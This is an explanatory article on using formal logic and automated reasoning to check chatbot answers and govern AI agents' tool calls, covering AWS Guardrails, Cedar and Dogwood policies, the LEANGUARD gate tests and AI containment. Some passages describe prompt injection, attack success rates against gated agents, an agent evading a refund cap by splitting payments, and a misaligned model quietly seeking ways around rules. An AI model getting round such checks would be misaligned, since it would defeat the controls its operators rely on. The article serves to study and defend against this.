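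Outside testing has been very limited. The AWS consultancy tecRacer tried the product on an invented insurer that covers damage by mythical creatures (tecRacer's *The cure?* (2025)). The policy caps coverage at 50 zombies. tecRacer asked the software to check the statement that basic insurance doesn't cover 51, and it returned Valid in one run and TranslationAmbiguous in another. tecRacer describes the inputs as identical, but the printed question has "hold" in one run and "held" in the other, so at most a trivial difference in wording was enough to lose the Valid result.

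Another of tecRacer's examples shows a gap in the rules or the translation. Under the policy, vampires and zombies can't share a coverage area, and each household is limited to four vampires. The chatbot said that a basic policy covered five vampires living with ten zombies. A reader would expect the verdict Invalid, but the software returned Satisfiable, which still withheld approval. Leonid Feinberg, chief executive of Verax AI, had told ITPro at the preview that the unpredictability of language models was too complex a problem for "such simple tools". These few examples don't prove him right, but they show that some of that unpredictability remains after a solver is added.

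### A proof about the translation

Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, observe that even 99.9% accuracy doesn't show a user whether a particular answer is right, whereas a symbolic check gives a result for each answer. They recommend such checks where people can state strict rules, checking takes few resources and violations would do serious harm.

Their main example is Sudoku. One neural network solved 98.3% of puzzles like those it had trained on, but only 3.2% of a set with fewer starting digits. A system that passed the digits to a logic solver obeyed the rules every time, provided that it had read the digits correctly. When the source is a staff handbook instead of a puzzle, reading it correctly is the hard part.

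The solver's proof covers only the formulas, not whether they mean the same as the English sentences they came from. Language models translate those sentences by making predictions. AWS said in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) that its tools "are not guessing or predicting accuracy", which is true of the solver but not of the language models. Cook was more careful when he told The Cognitive Revolution that the remaining doubt about the translation is "why we're 99%, not 100%."

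The main test suggests that agreement between translations removes less of that doubt than one might hope. With one translation, the software approved 27 of the 558 bad answers, or 4.8%. If three translations had gone wrong independently at that rate, all three would have been wrong together about once in 9,000 tries, and the main test would probably have produced no false approvals. It produced ten, so the translations must have shared some source of error. Perhaps the same sentences misled all three models, or perhaps the error was in the policy model, which every translation uses.

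Researchers at Case Western Reserve University and AWS, including four of An's co-authors, have since studied formal translations that give the expected verdict but have the wrong meaning (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Solver Verdicts*). For example, a model might write "less than" instead of "greater than". If each version has values that satisfy it, the solver reports "satisfiable" for both. In a test set of 950 translations by language models, 260 had the same verdict as a reference translation but a different meaning. Those problems weren't company policies, so the proportion doesn't carry over to AWS's product, but the result does show that a matching verdict is weak evidence of a correct translation.

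The team then compared ways of spotting the faulty translations. Each method scored every translation, and the team measured how often a faithful translation scored higher than a faulty one. The solver's verdict alone achieved 50%, no better than chance, and voting among five samples achieved 86%. The best method, at 96%, was itself a statistical judge, a language model trained for the task. On a set of disputed cases, that model achieved only 68% when the standard was a panel of language models' interpretation of the text instead of the reference translation.

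Some errors come from what the translation leaves out. AWS gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy model has a variable for having a doctor's note but none for whether the note is genuine, the software may return Valid. That result would be correct for the formula the solver checked, which omits the fact that the note is fake.

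### When people disagree about the rule

A faithful translation isn't always possible, because the original rule may have more than one reasonable meaning. Ryanair's policy says passengers "may be entitled" to a refund if their departure is delayed by at least five hours. An and colleagues couldn't tell whether this applied only to people who then decided not to travel. They also found it unclear what should happen if a death occurs on the day of travel instead of before it. The airline can choose an answer, but a passenger may reasonably have read the policy differently.

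Even technical requirements have this problem. Hall and Eiers had a language model formalise each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine five times, and a solver found differences in meaning for 12 of the requirements. One requirement set a limit for detecting air at flow rates of "0 to 200" millilitres per minute and the next set a limit for "200 to 400", so it was unclear which limit applied at exactly 200. After a language model rewrote the 12 requirements, all the formalisations agreed. The rewriting made the requirements clearer, but only an engineer could say whether they described how the machine should behave.

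Checking for contradictions doesn't solve the problem either. Hall and Eiers put a fault into each of the 64 requirements, one at a time. One fault reversed a rule that the machine must disconnect the patient and sound an alarm when the dialysis fluid is too cold. None of the 64 faults made the rules contradict each other. The researchers caught 63 by comparing the faulty rules with the correct ones, but a company formalising its handbook for the first time has no correct version to compare with.

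Cook calls getting the specification right "by far" the hardest part of the work. On The Cognitive Revolution, he illustrated this with the rule that data at rest must be encrypted. Someone has to decide whether a toy encryption device from a cereal box counts as encryption. "At rest" also needs defining, because data could circle the world through a network and never reach a disk. If that counts as rest, the requirement probably fails, because the engineers only proved something about stored data. Cook reckoned he had already gone through three or four refinements in what he called a very simple case.

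People can disagree again after the proof attempt. Cook described showing three engineers what looks like a bug. One says it is a bug, and the other two insist that it could never happen in practice. In his experience, the only way to settle the argument is to build a working exploit. An exploit can't settle a dispute over what a refund policy means, so someone with the authority to interpret the policy has to decide.

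## Can the same method govern AI agents and the code they write?

An agent's actions are in one way easier to check than a chatbot's answers. A chatbot's sentences have to be translated into logic before anything can be proved about them, and the proof is only as good as the translation. An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests such as "pay invoice 17, $400" that software can compare directly with a rule, though people still have to supply the rule.

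Cook told Software Engineering Daily that people should start by writing down what they mean by terms such as confidentiality and availability. Language models help translate these definitions into logic. Before an agent's command or program runs, a tool checks that it can't break those rules. If people later dislike a rule, they can change it and replay the agent's past actions to see what would have happened. The replay is reliable only up to the first action the new rule would have blocked, because the agent would have done something else from there.

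### No payment before approval

Many rules for agents concern the order of events, so Cook wants to write them in temporal logic. "No payment before approval" becomes:

`always (pay → once approve)`

Here "once" means "at some earlier point". Whenever the agent pays an invoice, somebody must already have approved it. Consider two sequences:

| Step | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoice 17 arrives | Invoice 17 arrives |
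| 2 | The manager approves it | The agent tries to pay it |
| 3 | The agent tries to pay it | The manager approves it |

In the permitted sequence, the checker looks back from step 3, finds the approval and lets the payment through. In the forbidden one, it looks back from step 2, finds only the invoice's arrival and blocks the payment. If the agent tries again after step 3, it will succeed.

Under this rule, the agent could pay the same invoice twice after one approval. In the All Things Distributed interview, Cook described a stricter pattern, in which calls to two procedures must alternate. If approvals and payments alternate for each invoice, every payment needs a new approval.

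Cook wants assurance that "bad things don't happen and good things eventually do happen". Computer scientists call the first property safety and the second liveness. "No payment before approval" is a safety rule. If the agent breaks it, it does so at a definite moment, so a checker that monitors every call can intervene. "The agent eventually pays every approved invoice" is a liveness rule. However long an invoice has waited, the agent might still pay it tomorrow, so no finite record can show that the agent has broken the rule.

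A checker that can only allow or block calls can't make an agent pay, and an agent that does nothing will never break a safety rule. A 30-day deadline would make a late payment detectable, but somebody would still have to act on it. Proving in advance that the payment will happen requires reasoning about the program that makes it, as Cook did with the loops in Windows drivers.

### Checking calls at the gateway

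AWS sells a checker of this kind, Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which it launched in 2025. Two AWS scientists, Liana Hadarean and Jean-Baptiste Tristan, explain the design in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*. They treat the language model as untrusted because it can hallucinate a harmful action or follow malicious instructions hidden in something it reads, an attack called prompt injection. The model can affect the outside world only through tools, so AWS puts the check in a gateway between the agent and its tools, where the model can't alter it.

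The gateway blocks every call that no rule permits. Customers write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language from AWS, or describe them in English for a language model to translate. This rule would let an agent pay invoices under $500:

`permit (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"PayInvoice", resource) when { context.input.amount < 500 };`

A "forbid" rule has the same form and overrides any "permit". Cedar has no loops and stores nothing between requests, so decisions are quick and a solver can analyse a whole set of rules. Hadarean and Tristan describe a bulk discount for orders of at least 50 items, except limited editions. Someone changes the exception to "limited editions, if the order exceeds 200 items". An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the extra condition looks like a tightening. The solver reports that the new rules are more permissive.

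Cedar evaluates only the current request, so it can't express "no payment before approval" unless the request itself includes the approval. AWS has since released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to what the agent has already done, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026). The example in AWS's *Temporal policies* lets an agent sell shares only if someone approved a sale of the same number of the same shares within the past hour. As printed, the rule would allow that sale twice. Dogwood can also count events, so a customer could add a limit.

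Mathematics gives a reason to check actions instead of text. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that, for a language model that could produce any text, software can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if the policy is decidable. It is undecidable, in general, whether a piece of text would cause harm when someone runs it as a program, but it is easy to check whether an approval appears in a log before a payment. The paper therefore favours controlling agents at the point where they act, but adds that perfect enforcement doesn't make a policy the right one.

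Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, tested a similar gate, with rules written in Lean, on five fairly small language models doing customer service tasks. Without the gate, the agents made at least 33 calls that changed data in breach of the rules. With it, they made none. The design guarantees that zero as long as every call goes through the gate and the gate has accurate facts, so the other results are more informative:

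| | No gate | Gate | Gate that explains refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Episodes where a judge saw a breach of the written policy | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

The judge was a language model and could be wrong. But the team had formalised only the parts of the written policy that a check on tool calls could enforce, so an agent could obey every formal rule and still break the policy.

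In a second test, attackers tried to make the agents do harmful things. The gate cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. It also cut the completion rate of harmless tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the agents had permission to read data but not to change it. An agent that finishes one task in eight is not very useful, but loosening its permissions without letting more attacks succeed would take more detailed rules.

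### Letting a language model guess the proof

Agents also write programs, which are harder to check than single calls because they can loop. A proof about a loop takes insight to find but only care to check, so a language model can propose proofs freely as long as a strict checker such as Lean verifies each one. Hallucinated proofs waste some time, but the checker rejects them.

This program adds the whole numbers from 0 to n − 1, where n is zero or more:

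```
i = 0
s = 0
while i < n:
    s = s + i
    i = i + 1
```

For n = 4 it computes 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. To prove that it always ends with s = n(n − 1)/2, one needs an inductive invariant, a statement that is true when the loop starts and stays true after every pass. A language model might propose "s = i(i − 1)/2 and 0 ≤ i ≤ n". The checker then has three things to verify:

- **At the start**, i and s are both 0. The formula gives 0, and 0 is between 0 and n.
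- **After each pass**, the new s is i(i − 1)/2 + i, which equals (i + 1)i/2. That is the formula with i + 1 in place of i. The pass ran only because i was less than n, so i + 1 is at most n.
- **At the end**, the loop has stopped, so i is at least n. The invariant says it is at most n. So i = n, and s = n(n − 1)/2.

If the model had proposed s = i(i + 1)/2, the check at the start would have succeeded. But after one pass, i is 1 and s is 0, while the formula gives 1 for s, so the checker would have rejected the proposal.

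The invariant describes the result if the loop ends. Proving that it ends requires a ranking function, a quantity that falls on every pass and can't fall forever. Here n − i works because it is a whole number that drops by one on each pass, and the invariant keeps it from going below zero.

Verifying a program that runs several threads at once also requires assumptions about what each thread may do to the others. Cook said on The Cognitive Revolution that finding all these things successfully often meant hiring someone with a PhD. Now a language model can propose them, leaving the kind of search that solvers do well.

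Cook told Software Engineering Daily that the few people at Amazon who could use theorem provers now run thousands of proof searches at once, for "1000X productivity gains". He gave no measurements to support this estimate. Some searches will fail and others will prove things that nobody needed, so running a thousand at once does not produce a thousand times as many useful proofs.

### Has proof changed programming?

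In the All Things Distributed interview, Cook predicted that AI coding tools and formal proof would "completely change how code is written" and said this was already happening at Amazon. Several projects from late 2026 are relevant to his prediction, but they show different things.

Brooker (2026), in *Project C2*, reports that AWS found over 800 bugs in 22 popular open-source projects by combining language models with automated reasoning. Many of the bugs appear only when events happen in an unlucky order. One round of Paxos, a method for getting computers to agree on a value, can happen in over 90,000 different orders with just three machines, even without counting lost messages. Brooker, an AWS vice president, says even leading models working alone can't diagnose and fix such bugs. He has a commercial reason to say this, since AWS is offering the technique to selected customers, but the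 projects' maintainers can confirm the bugs for themselves.

The 800 bugs are good evidence that logic helps to find faults, but they don't show that the 22 projects are now free of them. Proving that would mean covering every case, whereas one bad case is enough to find a bug.

The strongest evidence for Cook's forecast comes from outside AWS, from Anthropic, in which Amazon is a large investor. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude, in a project with its partner Theorem, wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it had found. These proofs show that particular faults are absent. This kind of work was much less reliable a year earlier. *FVSpec* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark of verified code with success rates ranging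 from 27% in Lean to 82% in Dafny, another language for verified programs.

Each of the new proofs has limits. One shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but it doesn't show that their answers are right. By contrast, the proof for the operating system kernel seL4 took 20 person-years and showed that its roughly 10,000 lines of code do what their specification requires. Proof now takes much less work, but some of the difference is because the new proofs establish less than seL4's did.

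AWS has also released BenchProofer, an open-source tool that turns a program's existing tests into formal verification tasks. According to Amazon Science's *BenchProofer* (2026), those tasks catch faulty solutions that tests alone miss. Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist who appeared with Cook on The Cognitive Revolution, had called for a benchmark that would push AI companies to compete on the quality of their models' code. BenchProofer makes such benchmarks easier to build, but they can only encourage that competition if the companies use them.

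AWS Greenlight is the newest product for governing agents. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as a preview. A language model drafts rules from a company's procedures and its agents' activity logs. Automated reasoning then checks for conflicts and for ways an agent could reach resources it shouldn't. Before accepting a change, a team can see which recorded calls it would block, which is close to the replay that Cook proposed. Delta Air Lines and the mortgage technology company LoanLogics plan to use Greenlight, but their plans don't show that it works.

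AI has made proofs much easier to produce, as Cook expected, but it is less clear that proof has changed how most programmers work. Greenlight is still in preview, Project C2 is open to few customers, and Cook says that some teams at Amazon choose not to use formal methods.

### What a proof about an agent leaves out

Undecidability still causes trouble in practice. Cook says that renaming a variable from x to y can turn a three-second proof search into one that takes 400 seconds or never finishes. Programmers change code constantly, so the proofs need constant repair. A gate that blocks whatever it can't decide in time is safe, but it may stop useful work.

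Proofs also depend on a description of the program's surroundings. The proof about the loop assumes that numbers can grow without limit. If s is an ordinary 32-bit integer, the sum no longer fits once n reaches 65,537, and the program can give a wrong answer despite the proof. Fisher recalled that the original version of CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, relied on assumptions about its parser that turned out to be false. Cook reduces this risk by modeling an unfamiliar component as something that might return any value, then proving that the program behaves correctly whatever it returns.

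An agent's surroundings include its tools. In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), the analyst Frank Dickson praises Greenlight for testing rules against every order in which an agent might call its tools. But he points out that the analysis assumes the tools return correct results. If an identity check wrongly returns "verified", the agent can obey every rule and still serve an impostor. Checking one gateway also doesn't show that the agent can't reach another.

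Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst quoted by CBINEWS, asks what happens when an agent tries something that no rule covers. Greenlight blocks calls to tools that nobody has approved, but an approved tool used in an unexpected way is harder to handle. For example, an agent that may give refunds under $500 could give a customer $2,000 in five refunds of $400. A Dogwood rule can cap the total, but only within one session and over at most 24 hours. AWS warns that the caller supplies the session's identifier and that a new session starts a new count.

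Cook replies that people can refine the rules after something goes wrong. On The Cognitive Revolution, he said that a team can turn a security incident into a property and check its code against that property from then on, so each incident improves many future systems. This is an advantage over a warning in a training manual. The approach works best for mistakes that a company can survive and reverse, because the team adds the rule only after the first one has caused harm.

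He also doubts that better safety technology will simply make systems safer. "Every safety technology just allows us to push even harder," he said, comparing it to people driving faster in safer cars. He remembered a company that ran device drivers outside the kernel for protection, then moved them into the kernel because some games ran slowly. AWS promotes Greenlight as a way for companies to delegate more complex work to agents. If they do, the riskier tasks will offset some of the added safety.

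### Containing a powerful AI

Cook made the remark about pushing harder when Labenz asked whether proof could stop an out-of-control AI from hacking out of a sealed computer system. Fisher thought formal methods would help if people focused wholly on containment. Cook agreed, and said he had come from a meeting on that subject, which covered virtualisation, sandboxing and policies for AI.

Fisher gave a good example from a DARPA programme that ran from 2011 to 2016. Researchers used seL4 to separate the software on an unmanned Boeing helicopter into compartments. They let a team of professional hackers put any code they liked in the camera's compartment, then attack the rest of the system during a flight with two test pilots on board. The hackers kept crashing the camera software, but the separation held and the pilots noticed nothing. Those attackers were human, though, and Fisher thinks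 the hardware would still offer a way in.

This kind of containment concerns an AI's actions, not its aims. Cook talks about conduct under stated rules, and he doesn't claim logic can show whether a model has good aims. Sankar and colleagues likewise say their guarantee covers the agent's actions but not its reasoning. A model with bad aims could pass every check while looking for a way around the rules that nobody had thought to block.

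*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a more ambitious approach, which requires a mathematical model of how an AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that gives a checkable guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to that model. Cook's rules can simply forbid an agent from sending a particular message, whereas this specification would have to cover what the message does to the people who read it.

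Andrew Dickson (2024) argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, that strong guarantees of this kind are out of reach for the most serious threats. He wrote that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has models or measurements of the physical world good enough to extend a proof to something as complicated as human biology. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that their guarantees hold only relative to the world model, so the dispute is about how good such a model can get. Cook's approach to agents avoids much of this difficulty because a tool call is already made of symbols. For the same reason, its guarantee covers the call but not what the tool then does in the world.
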